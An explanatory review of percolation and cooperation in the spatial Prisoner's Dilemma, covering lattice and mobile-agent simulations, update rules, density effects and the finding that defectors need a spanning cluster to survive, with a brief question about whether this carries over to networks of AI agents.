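# Percolation of Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma, and Whether It Applies to Networks of AI Agents

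## What are the spatial Prisoner's Dilemma and percolation?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players in which each gains by exploiting the other, although both do better if neither does so than if both do. In the spatial Prisoner's Dilemma, each member of a population plays only with its neighbours on a grid, in a network or on a plane. Biologists, economists and physicists use it to study how cooperation can last among players who respond only to payoffs. Percolation theory comes from statistical physics and probability. It deals with connectedness, including how densely randomly scattered pieces must lie before they join into a cluster that reaches from one side of a system to the other.

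*Percolation and cooperation with mobile agents* (Vainstein, Brito and Arenzon, 2014) combined the two subjects. In its simulation of moving players, defectors survived only where they formed one connected cluster across the whole system. Whether anything similar could hold in a network of AI agents depends on how well the agents fit the assumptions such models make about the game, the players' contacts and how players change their behaviour. No published study appears to have measured this effect directly in such a network.

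### The game and its payoffs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives R, the reward. If both defect, each receives P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, so a player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, T instead of R against a cooperator and P instead of S against a defector. But if both defect, each gets P, which is less than the R they would have received if both had cooperated.

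Much of the spatial literature uses a simplified version of the game with one adjustable number, the temptation T, which is more than 1. A player scores 1 for mutual cooperation, T for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. Many authors write b instead of T.

| Payoff to the player | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | 0 |
| Player defects | T | 0 |

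In these models, cooperators cooperate with everyone and defectors defect against everyone. Neither remembers past encounters or retaliates.

This simplification makes P and S equal, so a player who faces a defector loses nothing by cooperating. Physicists call this version the "weak" Prisoner's Dilemma. The difference seems to matter little on a lattice. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review by Szabó and Fáth, reports that the spatial game behaves qualitatively the same when S is slightly below zero.

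Without spatial structure, defectors win. Suppose that anyone is equally likely to meet anyone else, which is what "well-mixed" means, and that a share ρ of the population cooperates. A cooperator then earns ρ per encounter on average, and a defector earns Tρ. With T = 1.5 and half the population cooperating, that is 0.5 against 0.75. Both types face the same mix of partners, so the defector stays ahead for as long as there is anyone left to exploit. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, trace the consequence with the replicator equation, in which a strategy grows or shrinks according to how its payoff compares with the population average:

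dρ/dt = ρ(1 − ρ)(π_C − π_D)

Here π_C and π_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. With the simplified payoffs, the last bracket equals −(T − 1)ρ. This is negative in any mixed population, so the share of cooperators falls towards zero, and everyone's payoff falls towards zero with it.

### Players on a lattice

In 1992 the biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May took away the mixing. They put one player on each site of a square lattice, like pieces on a very large chessboard, and let each play only with those nearby. May, in *Necessity and Chance*, describes the rules, which leave nothing to chance. One round goes as follows:

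1. Every player plays one game with each of its eight neighbours (the squares a chess king could reach) and one game with itself.
2. Every player adds up its payoffs.
3. Every site takes the strategy of the highest scorer among its present owner and the eight neighbours. All sites change together, and the next round begins.

May justifies the odd-looking game that each player plays with itself on the grounds that a "player" may stand for an organised group that holds a territory. The main conclusions also hold without this self-game.

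With T = 1.5, a single defector in a field of cooperators scores 8 × 1.5 = 12 against its eight neighbours and 0 against itself. Each of those neighbours scores 8, because one of its nine games is with the defector, and cooperators further out score 9. The defector's 12 is the highest score next to any of the eight neighbours, so when the sites update, all eight become defectors and form a block of nine with the original.

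The block does worse in the next round. Its central member meets only defectors and scores 0. A corner defector exploits five cooperators and scores 7.5, but the cooperator diagonally outside it scores 8, so the corner reverts to cooperation. As defectors spread, they become each other's neighbours and their payoffs drop. This doesn't happen in a well-mixed population, where defectors meet the same mix of partners as everyone else.

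The long-run outcome depends on T. May singles out the range between 1.8 and 2, where groups of cooperators and groups of defectors can each expand into the other's territory. The pattern keeps changing, but the share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318 for almost any starting arrangement. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026) traces the onset of chaotic behaviour in this deterministic rule to small local patterns that lose their stability.

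May also reports that cooperators and defectors persist together over a broad range of T when the sites are irregularly placed, when winning involves chance, or when players update one at a time instead of all at once. But in Szabó and Fáth's comparison, cooperators on a lattice with eight neighbours lasted only up to a lower value of T when players updated one at a time with a little noise. The straight fronts along which cooperators advance in the synchronised game become ragged, which favours defectors. So the finding that cooperation can persist is fairly robust, but the values of T at which it persists depend on the update rule.

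### How players change strategy

Nowak and May's rule is an extreme case of *imitation updating*, in which a player is more likely to copy a neighbour who earned more. Most later models add chance. In the simulation by Vainstein and colleagues, a player picks one neighbour at random. If that neighbour earned more, the player copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs; otherwise the player keeps its own. The probability is the difference divided by T times the larger of the two players' degrees (their numbers of neighbours), which keeps it between 0 and 1.

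Hauert and Szabó use a smoother formula, common in the physics literature. Player x copies neighbour y with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(π_x − π_y)/K])

where π_x and π_y are the two players' payoffs and K is the *noise*. Noise governs how often players copy someone who earned less. If the neighbour earned 0.5 less, a player copies it less than 1% of the time at K = 0.1, but about 38% of the time at K = 1. At very large K the payoffs no longer matter and the player in effect tosses a coin. As K goes to zero, nobody copies a lower earner. Noise in this sense differs from randomness in general: chance plays a large part in the rule of Vainstein and colleagues, but a player there never copies someone who earned less, so the noise is zero.

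Under *myopic updating*, a player chooses the action with the higher payoff against its neighbours' current behaviour, rather than copying a neighbour. In a strict Prisoner's Dilemma that action is always defection, whatever the player's position or neighbours, so a group of cooperators gives its members no reason to keep cooperating. The spatial results about unconditional cooperators therefore depend heavily on imitation. With myopic players, some cooperation persists only because players make mistakes.

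Szabó and Fáth point to another difference between the two rules. Imitation cannot bring back a strategy that has disappeared, because players can only copy strategies still in use, whereas a myopic player can take up an action that nobody around it uses. A population of imitators that has become all cooperators or all defectors therefore stays that way. Physicists call this an *absorbing state*, one that the dynamics can enter but not leave. A small rate of spontaneous strategy change would be enough to let the lost strategy return.

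*Coexistence* is the alternative, a lasting state in which both strategies are present. Strictly, a finite population of imitators whose updates involve chance will eventually reach an absorbing state, but the waiting time grows so fast with population size that no simulation of a large system would run long enough to see it. The average share of cooperators can mislead, because it is 50% if half of all runs end with only cooperators and half with only defectors, even though no run contains a lasting mixture. Vainstein and colleagues therefore measure coexistence by subtracting the fraction of runs that end in full cooperation from the average share of cooperators.

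### Percolation

*Percolation on complex networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces percolation with the example of a porous stone under water, where water reaches the core only if enough of the pores connect. In the version closest to the lattice game, each site of a large square lattice is filled with probability p, independently of the others. Two filled sites belong to the same cluster if a chain of filled sites links them, each sharing a side with the next.

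At p = 0.3 there are only small islands. As p rises, the islands grow and merge, and at about 59%, the percolation threshold, one cluster spans the whole lattice. Nobody has derived the exact threshold for the square lattice. *Site and bond percolation thresholds of all k-uniform tilings with k≤10* (Elisov, 2026) gives a numerical value of 0.592746. The threshold for a triangular lattice is exactly 1/2.

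The threshold also depends on who counts as a neighbour. If diagonal contacts count, as they do in Nowak and May's game, filled sites link up more easily. Elisov cites an exact relation in which the thresholds with and without diagonals add up to 100%, so the threshold with eight neighbours is about 41%.

Only large systems have a sharp threshold. On a lattice of two by two sites, a filled path from top to bottom exists if either column is full, which happens with probability 2p² − p⁴. This probability rises gradually, from 17% at p = 0.3 to 44% at p = 0.5 and 87% at p = 0.8. On a 100 by 100 lattice, the probability of such a path climbs from almost 0 to almost 1 within a narrow band around p = 0.593, and on an infinite lattice it jumps from 0 to 1. Researchers who study sizes in between have to choose a convention for locating the threshold. Vainstein and colleagues, most of whose runs had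 1,024 players, placed the threshold for the network of contacts at the point where a percolating cluster appeared with probability one half. In a population of twenty players, there is no clear answer to whether a cluster percolates.

Many networks have no geometry. A web of acquaintances, for example, has no left and right sides for a cluster to connect. Li and colleagues instead look at how the largest cluster's share of all nodes changes as the network grows. The share shrinks towards zero below the threshold but stays fixed above it, however large the network becomes. A cluster that keeps a fixed share is called a "giant cluster", and it takes the place of the spanning cluster. Because this definition compares networks of different sizes, a single network of fixed size cannot show whether percolation occurs.

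Percolation, too, depends on the network's structure. In a random network whose nodes have four links on average, a giant cluster appears once 25% of the nodes are filled, compared with 59% on the square lattice, where every site also has four neighbours.

### Three meanings of the word in games

Researchers who study spatial games use "percolation" to describe how connected the network of contacts is, a type of extinction, and how connected the players who share a strategy are. These three things can occur separately.

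*Geometric percolation* concerns the contact graph, the network of who plays with whom, regardless of their strategies. On a completely filled lattice it is trivial, because everyone is connected to everyone else through neighbours. It is no longer trivial when some sites are empty or players move. In the model of Vainstein and colleagues, two players are in contact if they are closer than a set radius, so whether the contacts percolate depends only on geometry.

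*Directed percolation* describes how something that spreads survives or dies out over time. The name comes from liquid draining through porous rock, where it can only move downwards. In the spatial version of the game, time corresponds to depth and a strategy corresponds to the liquid. The strategy can spread to neighbouring sites or vanish from the ones it holds, but it can't reappear once it has vanished from every site. Many models of this sort follow the same mathematical laws near the point of extinction, whatever their details, so physicists group them into the directed percolation class. Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators on a square lattice die out in this way. As r, the cost of cooperating divided by its net benefit, rises towards a critical value r_c of about 0.0211, the share of cooperators falls as (r_c − r)^β, with β about 0.57, which is consistent with that class.

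Their snapshot of the lattice just short of that point shows cooperators in scattered clumps, surrounded by defectors. Cooperators persist there even though no cluster of them spans the lattice. Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, found that the transition where defectors die out is also in the directed percolation class. A transition in this class is therefore not evidence that the surviving strategy forms a spanning cluster.

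In the remaining sense, percolation means that players with the same strategy form a spanning cluster. In *Cooperation percolation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Yang, Rong and Wang (2015) studied clusters of cooperators on a square lattice with four neighbours, where players took turns copying the best scorer nearby. For T below 4/3, a giant cluster of cooperators emerged if cooperators made up more than about 75.5% of the starting population. For T between 3/2 and 2, the threshold was about 95.5%. For T between 4/3 and 3/2, a giant cluster emerged only if every player started as a cooperator, because even a single defector grew into a net of defectors that cut the cooperators into small clusters.

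These thresholds are well above 59%, a figure that assumes each site is filled independently. Yang and colleagues began with a random arrangement, but some cooperators then switched strategy during play, and copying made neighbours alike, so the final clusters were no longer random. We therefore can't use the threshold for random filling to predict the share at which a strategy will percolate once the game has run.

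Vainstein and colleagues propose that defectors need a percolating cluster made up only of defectors to survive. This cluster requires a contact graph that percolates, since its members must be in contact with one another. A well-connected population may still lack such a cluster, because its defectors may be in separate groups. In the researchers' simulation, separate groups either grew until they percolated or died out.

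## Why do clusters of cooperators survive, and how does population density matter?

Small, separate groups of cooperators often last in lattice models, and some of them grow, whereas such groups of defectors did not last in the mobile-agent simulation. The reason is what players earn where cooperators and defectors meet. Population density also matters, because empty sites can shield cooperators from defectors but also cut cooperators off from one another.

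### What players earn at a border

On a square lattice with four neighbours per site, the simplified payoffs and players who don't play against themselves, a player's score depends only on its own strategy and how many of its neighbours cooperate.

| Cooperating neighbours | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Defector earns if T = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | T | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2T | 2.8 |
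| 3 | 3 | 3T | 4.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4T | 5.6 |

Suppose cooperators fill one half of the lattice and defectors the other, with a straight border between them. A cooperator on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. A defector on the border has one cooperating neighbour and earns T. If all players simultaneously copy the highest scorer nearby, every defector in the front row switches, and the border moves one row into the defectors' territory.

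A lone cooperator earns 0 while the defectors around it earn T, so it switches to defection. Two adjacent cooperators earn 1 each, which is still less than T, so they switch too. In a two-by-two block, each cooperator earns 2. At T = 1.4, the eight defectors alongside the block earn only 1.4, so they all switch, making a cluster of twelve cooperators. Eight more defectors switch in the next round. The four defectors in the notches at the corners don't switch in that round, because each touches two cooperators and earns 2.8. They switch one round later, when the cooperators beside them earn 3. Vainstein and Arenzon (2015), in *Spatial social dilemmas*, identify the two-by-two block as the smallest cluster of cooperators that can grow at this value of T.

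Diagonal borders also do not move under the same rule. Each player along a diagonal border has two cooperating neighbours, so the defectors earn 2.8 and the cooperators earn 2. The cooperators keep their strategy only because each also has a neighbour further inside the cluster who earns 4.

Defectors spread where cooperators surround them. A defector with cooperators on three sides earns 4.2, more than a cooperator deep inside a cluster, so its neighbours copy it. This happens when growing clusters of cooperators approach each other and trap defectors in between. Vainstein and Arenzon describe how the trapped defectors then multiply until gains and losses balance.

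The table also shows why 4/3 and 3/2 recur as critical values of T. They are the only values between 1 and 2 where the ranking of scores changes. Above 4/3, a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns more than any cooperator can. Above 3/2, a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns more than a cooperator on a straight border. In simulations of a full lattice under this rule, cooperators dominate below 4/3, both strategies persist between the two values, and defectors dominate above 3/2.

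Cooperators do much worse when a player compares itself with one random neighbour instead of the best of them. A cooperator on a diagonal border may then compare itself with the defector who earns 2.8 and not with the richer cooperator behind it. Straight borders are also affected. If a single defector there switches, the new cooperator earns 1 while the three defectors around it earn 1.4, 2.8 and 2.8, so it will probably switch back. This greatly lowers the temptation that cooperators can tolerate. According to Peng and Li (2021), in *Organization of cooperation in fractal structures*, a full square lattice ends with only defectors even at T = 1.05 when players imitate one neighbour at a time with noise K = 0.1.

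### How cooperators invade a population of defectors

Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, studied how cooperators can establish themselves when almost everyone defects. They used a square lattice with eight neighbours per site and no empty sites. A cooperator gave up c to give each neighbour a benefit b, so a player facing a defector did strictly worse by cooperating. Players updated their strategies one at a time and copied only players with higher payoffs, by much the same rule as in the mobile-agent simulation. Each run began with a small square of cooperators in the middle of the lattice.

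When the cost was below about 6% of the benefit, the cooperators spread as one contiguous cluster with strips of defectors inside it. Between about 6% and 15%, defectors cut the cluster apart and the cooperators survived as many compact islands. Cooperators in this range therefore survived without a cluster spanning the lattice, as they did in Hauert and Szabó's simulation. Above about 15%, every invasion failed.

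At every cost at which cooperators survived, at least three quarters of their contacts were with other cooperators. This is *network reciprocity*, the survival of cooperation because cooperators mostly meet other cooperators. Compact clusters help because they have a shorter border with defectors. Fu and colleagues found that in the snowdrift game, where cooperating is the better reply to a defector, cooperators instead formed thin, branching clusters, and even a lone cooperator could persist.

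In a successful invasion, the cooperators and nearby defectors first rearranged themselves, while the total number of cooperators rose very slowly. The patch of cooperators then expanded at a steady speed, so the number of cooperators grew with the square of time. The size of the founding group mattered most near the 15% limit. Fu and colleagues compared founding squares of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 15 by 15, and found that larger squares survived more often.

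They conclude that close to the limit, cooperators need clusters of about 60 members. That number is an average over the clusters present, weighted by their size, so it isn't a strict minimum. In one of their runs, at a cost of 14%, a founding group of only 25 spread to the edge of the lattice.

### Lattices with empty sites

So far every site has had a player. In 2001, Vainstein and Arenzon, in *Disordered Environments in Spatial Games*, left some sites of a four-neighbour lattice permanently empty and let the remaining players copy the best scorer nearby. At very low densities, most players have no neighbours and keep the strategy they started with. As density rises, cooperation falls at first because more players form isolated pairs, and if one player in a pair defects, both end up defecting. If half the players start as cooperators, only a quarter of those in isolated pairs are still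 cooperating at the end.

At higher densities, the outcome depended on T. Cooperators did best on a full lattice when T was below 4/3 and on the emptiest lattice when T was above 3/2. Between these values, their share of the population peaked when about 95% of the sites were occupied, and could be almost 40% higher than on a full lattice. The few empty sites held the borders between groups in place, so defectors could not spread through the population. A density of 95% is far above the percolation threshold of 59%, where the players become connected, so the best density for cooperation under this rule was unrelated to that threshold.

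Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *If players are sparse social dilemmas are too*, obtained a different result with noisy imitation. They simulated the Prisoner's Dilemma on four lattices: square, honeycomb (three neighbours per site), triangular (six) and cubic (also six, in three dimensions). They placed players on a random fraction of the sites and made half of them cooperators. The game then repeated these steps:

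1. A randomly chosen player and one of its neighbours, also chosen at random, each add up their payoffs against all their neighbours.
2. The first player tries to pass its strategy to the neighbour. It succeeds with the probability in Hauert and Szabó's imitation formula, with K replaced by kK, where k is the number of neighbours per site on a full lattice and K = 0.1.

On the square lattice, this gives a player who earned 1 less than its neighbour a probability of about 8% of passing on its strategy. The lattices had 200 to 1,200 sites along each side, and each run gave every player between 10,000 and a million chances on average.

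As density rose from low levels, the share of cooperators at first fell from one half along the same curve for every T, because isolated defectors exploited the few cooperators they could reach. The share kept falling when T was high, but at lower T it recovered, peaked at an intermediate density and declined again as the lattice filled. Wang and colleagues report that the peak lay slightly above the percolation threshold on all four lattices, most clearly when T was near the point where cooperators would normally die out.

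The proposed explanation for the peak in cooperation is how well the population is connected. Below the percolation threshold, empty sites keep clusters of cooperators apart. Far above it, defectors have enough contacts to break those clusters up. Just above it, cooperators can link up across the system while defectors still have few contacts through which to exploit them. The best density is slightly above the threshold because some players are defectors, and the cooperators must form a cluster that spans the system without them.

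### Do the thresholds match?

Wang and colleagues appear to quote the wrong thresholds for their experiment. Their study removes players, so the thresholds for site percolation apply, which is the random filling of sites described earlier. In bond percolation, every site is filled and each link is kept or removed separately. *An investigation of site-bond percolation on many lattices*, by Tarasevich and van der Marck, lists thresholds for both kinds, and the quoted numbers match the bond values.

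| Lattice | Neighbours | Threshold quoted in the study | Link threshold | Site threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5927 |
| Honeycomb | 3 | 0.6527 | 0.6527 | 0.6970 |
| Triangular | 6 | 0.3472 | 0.3473 | 0.5 |
| Cubic | 6 | 0.2488 | 0.2488 | 0.3116 |

*Honeycomb Lattices with Defects* (2015) gives the same two values for the honeycomb lattice, and *Percolation thresholds on 3-dimensional lattices with 3 nearest neighbors* (2012) gives them for the cubic lattice.

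The difference between the quoted and correct thresholds affects whether percolation can explain the peak in cooperation. When half the sites of a square lattice are filled, the players form only small, separate groups, and no cluster of cooperators can span the system. Percolation of cooperators therefore could not cause a peak at a density just above 0.5. It could still explain a peak just above 0.59, in which case only the quoted thresholds would need correcting. Wang and colleagues plot the peaks for the Prisoner's Dilemma without listing their densities, so their statement that the peaks lie close to the threshold needs checking against the site values. The quoted and correct thresholds differ most for the triangular lattice, where they are about 0.35 and 0.5.

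Some of the evidence still holds after the correction. The four lattices are in the same order on both lists, and the peaks match that order at its two ends, with the honeycomb lattice needing the highest density and the cubic lattice the lowest. The best density is lower on the cubic lattice than on the triangular lattice, although both have six neighbours per site. A difference in percolation thresholds would explain this, but the number of neighbours alone would not.

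The same researchers' work on a related game also suggests that the error is in the quoted numbers. In a public goods game, players contribute to a common pool, which is multiplied and shared equally among contributors and free-riders. In *Percolation threshold determines the optimal population density for public cooperation* (2012), Wang, Szolnoki and Perc had each player take part in up to five overlapping groups. This time they used the site thresholds. Cooperation peaked at a density of 0.62 on the square lattice, where the threshold is 0.59, and at about 0.55 on the triangular lattice, where it is 0.5.

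Wang and colleagues also show three snapshots of the square lattice. The clusters of cooperators are separated by empty sites at a density of 0.4 and by defectors at 0.95. At 0.71, the cooperators form one giant cluster. The snapshots were specially prepared to illustrate the proposed mechanism, and they do not show how often cooperators percolate at each density.

### Noise and local structure

Peng and Li tested the case where the link thresholds do apply. They kept all 10,000 players on a square lattice, removed links at random and used noisy imitation with K = 0.1. The share of cooperators peaked when the fraction of links remaining was at or slightly above the link threshold of 1/2.

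Their explanation relies less on a spanning cluster than Wang and colleagues' does. Near the threshold, the network consists of small, compact groups with few connections between them. Suppose a single player with two neighbours links a group of cooperators to a group of defectors, and T = 1.05. If the linking player defects, it earns 1.05 from its one cooperating neighbour. That neighbour may earn 3 from its own group, in which case its chance of copying the linking player at a given attempt is about 3 in a billion. If the linking player cooperates instead, it earns 1 and the defector next to it earns 1.05. Because these scores are so close, the defector has about a 38% chance of copying it. Cooperation therefore spreads across the link far more easily than defection.

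The peak at the percolation threshold appears only if players sometimes copy a neighbour who earned less. When Peng and Li ruled that out, the peak disappeared, although removing some links still helped cooperators. Noise also separates the results of Wang and colleagues from those of the earlier study, which found a peak at 95%. Wang and colleagues found that under the copy-the-best rule, the population often froze in an arrangement that depended on how the run began, and that a little randomness in copying removed most of this dependence. The finding that the best density is near the percolation threshold therefore applies to noisy imitation, and may not hold in models where players copy only higher earners.

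A network at its percolation threshold is not always good for cooperators, either. Peng and Li point to random networks with an average of one link per node, which are exactly at the threshold. No cooperators survived in earlier simulations of these networks. The largest cluster in such a network is stringy and lacks the compact groups in which cooperators could support each other.

### What happens without imitation

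Wang and colleagues replaced imitation with myopic updating on the square lattice to test whether the peak depends on strategies spreading between players. A randomly chosen player switched actions with a probability given by the same kind of formula, applied to the payoffs of its own two actions, again with K = 0.1.

The peak disappeared in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The share of cooperators fell as density rose, whatever the value of T, and nothing special happened at the percolation threshold.

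The decline follows from the rule. A player with n cooperating neighbours would earn n by cooperating and nT by defecting. If those neighbours stay as they are, the player cooperates for a fraction of the time equal to

1 / (1 + exp[n(T − 1)/(kK)])

With T = 1.5 on the square lattice, the probability of cooperating is 50% for a player with no cooperating neighbours, 22% with one, 8% with two and less than 1% with four. Each additional cooperating neighbour makes defection more attractive, and it makes no difference whether the neighbours belong to a larger cluster.

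This control may remove too much. Myopic players in a Prisoner's Dilemma gain nothing from clustering, so the test removes the advantage of cooperative clusters of every size and cannot isolate the role of percolation. The stag hunt results partly address this objection, because cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator in that game, so a group of myopic cooperators can hold together. With imitation, the whole population came to cooperate once the density exceeded the threshold. When players updated myopically, whether the population moved towards cooperation or defection as density rose depended on the payoffs, and the threshold again played no role.

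The population's connectedness affected cooperation when players copied one another, because strategies then spread through their contacts. In the control, where players worked out their own best reply, the same lattice with the same empty sites had no critical density for cooperation. Whether percolation applies to AI agents therefore depends largely on whether they imitate one another.

### When players can move into the empty sites

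Empty sites also give players room to move, and movement can shift the density that cooperators need. In Vainstein and Arenzon's 2015 study, each player picked a random neighbouring site and, if it was empty, moved there with probability m. Players again copied the best scorer nearby. Without movement, some cooperators survive at low density because they happen to sit in isolated groups that contain no defectors, but they lose this protection when players can move.

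Whether cooperators survived depended on the order of events. In one version, players collected their payoffs, copied and then moved. With T = 1.4 and very little movement (m = 0.01), cooperators survived only above a density close to the site threshold of 0.59, and more movement raised the density they needed. Below that density, cooperators who moved away from their clusters tended to become defectors, and nothing made up for the loss.

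In the other version, players moved after collecting their payoffs but before copying. With m = 1, cooperators took over the whole population at densities between about 0.18 and 0.73. Near the lower end, most players were alone or in pairs, so there was no spanning cluster. A cooperator who had just earned 1 from a partner could step next to a defector who had earned nothing, and the defector would then copy the cooperator.

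Vainstein and Arenzon also show a run in which movement came last, with a density of 0.7 and m = 0.1. The cooperators gathered in isolated groups, while the defectors were connected across the whole lattice.

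## What was found about defectors that do not percolate?

Vainstein and colleagues varied the density of a population of moving players. Above a certain density, cooperators and defectors coexisted, and the defectors could form a cluster that spanned the population. Below it, the spanning clusters of defectors broke up and everyone eventually cooperated. The two changes happened at the same density, so the researchers concluded that defectors need a percolating cluster to survive.

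### Disks that move and play

The players are on a square that wraps around, so a player who leaves on the right comes back in on the left. Each player is a hard disk, which means no two players can overlap. Two players are neighbours if their centres are closer together than the interaction radius, r_int.

Distances are in units of d, the spacing the players would have on a regular grid. Most runs had 1,024 players, so the square was 32d wide. The measure of crowding is the area fraction φ, the share of the square that the disks cover:

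φ = πr_P²/d²

where r_P is the radius of a disk. At φ = 0.37, for example, each disk is about 0.69d across.

The players start at random positions, and each has an even chance of being a cooperator or a defector. Each time step then goes as follows:

1. The simulation makes 1,024 attempts to move a player. Each move has a random direction and a length of 1% of r_int, and it fails if the disk would overlap another.
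2. Every player plays with all its current neighbours and adds up its payoffs, with T = 1.1.
3. Every player may copy one randomly chosen neighbour if that neighbour earned more, with the probability given earlier. All players update together.

The runs reported in most detail used an r_int of 1.87d, which gives each player about 11 neighbours. Suppose a cooperator and a defector each have 11 neighbours, nine of whom cooperate. The cooperator earns 9 and the defector earns 9.9, so if the cooperator picks this defector for comparison, it copies the defector with a probability of about 7%. A defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 2.2, and if it picks the same cooperator, it copies the cooperator with a probability of about 56%. Defectors are therefore much easier to convert when they mostly meet one another than when they have many cooperators around them.

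The players move slowly compared with how often they can copy. If nothing is in its way, a player needs about 2,900 time steps to drift a distance d, and it has a chance to copy at each step.

### The time course

Vainstein and colleagues followed populations with area fractions between 0.28 and 0.50, averaging over at least 100 runs. The share of cooperators fell from one half to its lowest point in about 100 steps, because defectors easily exploited small groups of cooperators. The remaining clusters of cooperators then began to grow.

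Crowding made almost no difference up to about step 1,000. This may be because the players moved slowly, since even an unobstructed player would have drifted only about 0.6d by then.

The share of cooperators then levelled off, at about 85% for area fractions near 0.37. Above about 0.37, the share stayed level and the two strategies coexisted. Below about 0.37, the share eventually rose until only cooperators were left. This took longer the closer the area fraction was to 0.37, and the time seemed to grow without limit.

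Defectors formed a percolating cluster in every run during the early fall in cooperation. After about step 1,000, the probability of such a cluster began to drop. It fell to zero at area fractions below 0.37 and settled at a positive value at higher fractions. A straight line fitted to the long-run values reaches zero at about 0.37, where coexistence also ends.

The percolation probability rises gradually from zero at this threshold rather than jumping to one. Just above 0.37, only a small fraction of the runs contain a spanning cluster of defectors at any given moment, although defectors still make up about 15% of the population on average. Some defectors therefore seem to survive for a time without a spanning cluster, perhaps because the cluster repeatedly breaks and re-forms. The evidence does not support a rule that defectors die out as soon as their cluster stops spanning the system.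 Just below the threshold, defectors eventually disappear, but they can last for a very long time first.

### The phase diagram

The outcome depends on the interaction radius as well as on crowding.

| Interaction radius | Area fraction | Long-run outcome | What percolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than a disk's diameter | Any | Strategies stay as they started, half and half | Nothing, because players never meet |
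| From a disk's diameter to about d | Any | Only defectors | Neither the contact graph nor, as a result, cooperators |
| Above about d | Below a threshold (0.37 at r_int = 1.87d) | Only cooperators | The contact graph, but not defectors |
| Above about d | Above that threshold | Coexistence | The contact graph and defectors |
| Very large | Any | Only defectors expected; not simulated | The contact graph |

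The first row is an exception to the claim that defectors need a percolating cluster to survive. If r_int is smaller than a disk's diameter, no player has neighbours, so no player changes strategy and isolated defectors last forever. Vainstein and colleagues call this coexistence trivial and exclude it from their main result.

Slightly larger radii let players meet, but only in small groups that do not support cooperation. Cooperators start to survive at about the radius where the contact graph percolates. For players of zero size, this threshold can be calculated by treating each player as the centre of a disk, with the disks placed at random on a plane and allowed to overlap. *Continuum Percolation Thresholds in Two Dimensions* (Mertens and Moore, 2012) found that a spanning cluster appears when the total area of the disks is about 1.128 times the area of the plane. If each disk has a radius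 of r_int/2, two disks overlap exactly when the players at their centres are neighbours. A player's neighbourhood has four times the area of such a disk, so at the threshold each player has on average 4 × 1.128, or about 4.5, neighbours. The interaction radius is then about 1.2d. For players that are hard disks, it is slightly smaller.

The threshold for defectors depends on the game as well as on geometry, and it is not always 0.37. Near r_int = d, coexistence begins at an area fraction of about 0.25.

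Population size can also affect the outcome. In part of the region labelled "only cooperators", some runs with 1,024 players ended with only defectors because the few cooperators left at the lowest point died out by chance. The researchers excluded these runs when locating the threshold for defector percolation. They repeated some simulations with up to 16,384 players, and the range of r_int in which cooperators took over agreed with the threshold from the smaller population. The match between percolation and survival is therefore less likely to result from the small population size.

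### How can a small minority span the population?

Near the threshold, only about 15% of the players are defectors. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that a random scattering of so few defectors would not percolate. With 11 neighbours per player, a defector would have on average

0.15 × 11 ≈ 1.65

neighbours who also defect. Percolation requires about 4.5, so defectors would have to make up about 41% of a randomly arranged population. The hard disks change these numbers a little, but not enough to close the gap.

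The spanning cluster must therefore come from how strategies spread. Copying makes neighbours alike, and defectors disappear where they can compare themselves with successful cooperators. Both processes could leave defectors in connected strands between clusters of cooperators.

Such a strand can cross a square 32d wide with as few as 18 players, because neighbours can be up to 1.87d apart. By comparison, 15% of the population is about 154 players.

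### Does percolation keep defectors alive?

In the simulation, defectors stop percolating and die out at about the same area fraction, but this does not show that one causes the other. Crowding could cause both. Vainstein and colleagues suggest that hard disks get in each other's way and stay near the same place for longer, and that this is probably why the strategies can coexist. If so, crowding might keep defectors alive between clusters of cooperators, and the spanning cluster of defectors might be a by-product.

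To separate these explanations, researchers could take two identical copies of a population in which both strategies coexist. In the first, they could convert just enough defectors to cooperators to break the spanning cluster into pieces. In the second, they could convert the same number of defectors, chosen so that the cluster stays connected. If defectors died out only in the first copy, that would be good evidence that they depend on the connection. Vainstein and colleagues did not run such a test. They also did not publish the lifetimes of individual groups, so their statement that isolated groups die out whatever their size is based on averages over whole populations.

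The percolation result also comes only from runs at T = 1.1, with one step length and one rule for copying. In other runs, the researchers varied T from 1.05 to 1.2 and the step length from zero to 5% of r_int, but they report only the share of cooperators for those.

The result can be different in the snowdrift game. Vainstein and Arenzon show snapshots of this game with players who move on a lattice. Only 30% of the sites are occupied, too few for any cluster of players to span the lattice, yet both cooperators and defectors are present. A cooperator gains something even from meeting a defector, so isolated defectors do not necessarily eliminate the cooperators around them.

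Vainstein and colleagues leave open whether defectors need a percolating cluster to survive in lattice models of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They also ask what would happen if some players never changed strategy. Permanent defectors could not die out, however isolated they were, so any such requirement could only apply to players who can switch.

### What if defection starts with one player?

Every run in the 2014 study began with about half the players defecting, and defectors percolated soon afterwards. The spanning cluster that survives above the threshold is left over from this early majority. The study therefore shows when defectors can persist after cooperators recover, but not whether a few defectors could establish themselves in a population that already cooperates. A single defector among cooperators would spread at first in this model, because it earns more than any of its neighbours.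 Nobody has reported whether its imitators would then percolate, die out or remain in separate groups.

Burgess, Lorenzi and colleagues (2017), in *Examining the role of individual movement in promoting coexistence*, used a different model, which started with one defector at the centre of 49,999 randomly scattered cooperators. Individuals moved at random between the points of a grid and played only with others at the same point. Their payoffs determined how many offspring they had, so the population size could change, and they did not imitate anyone. A defector earned 3.5 times as much from a cooperator as another cooperator did.

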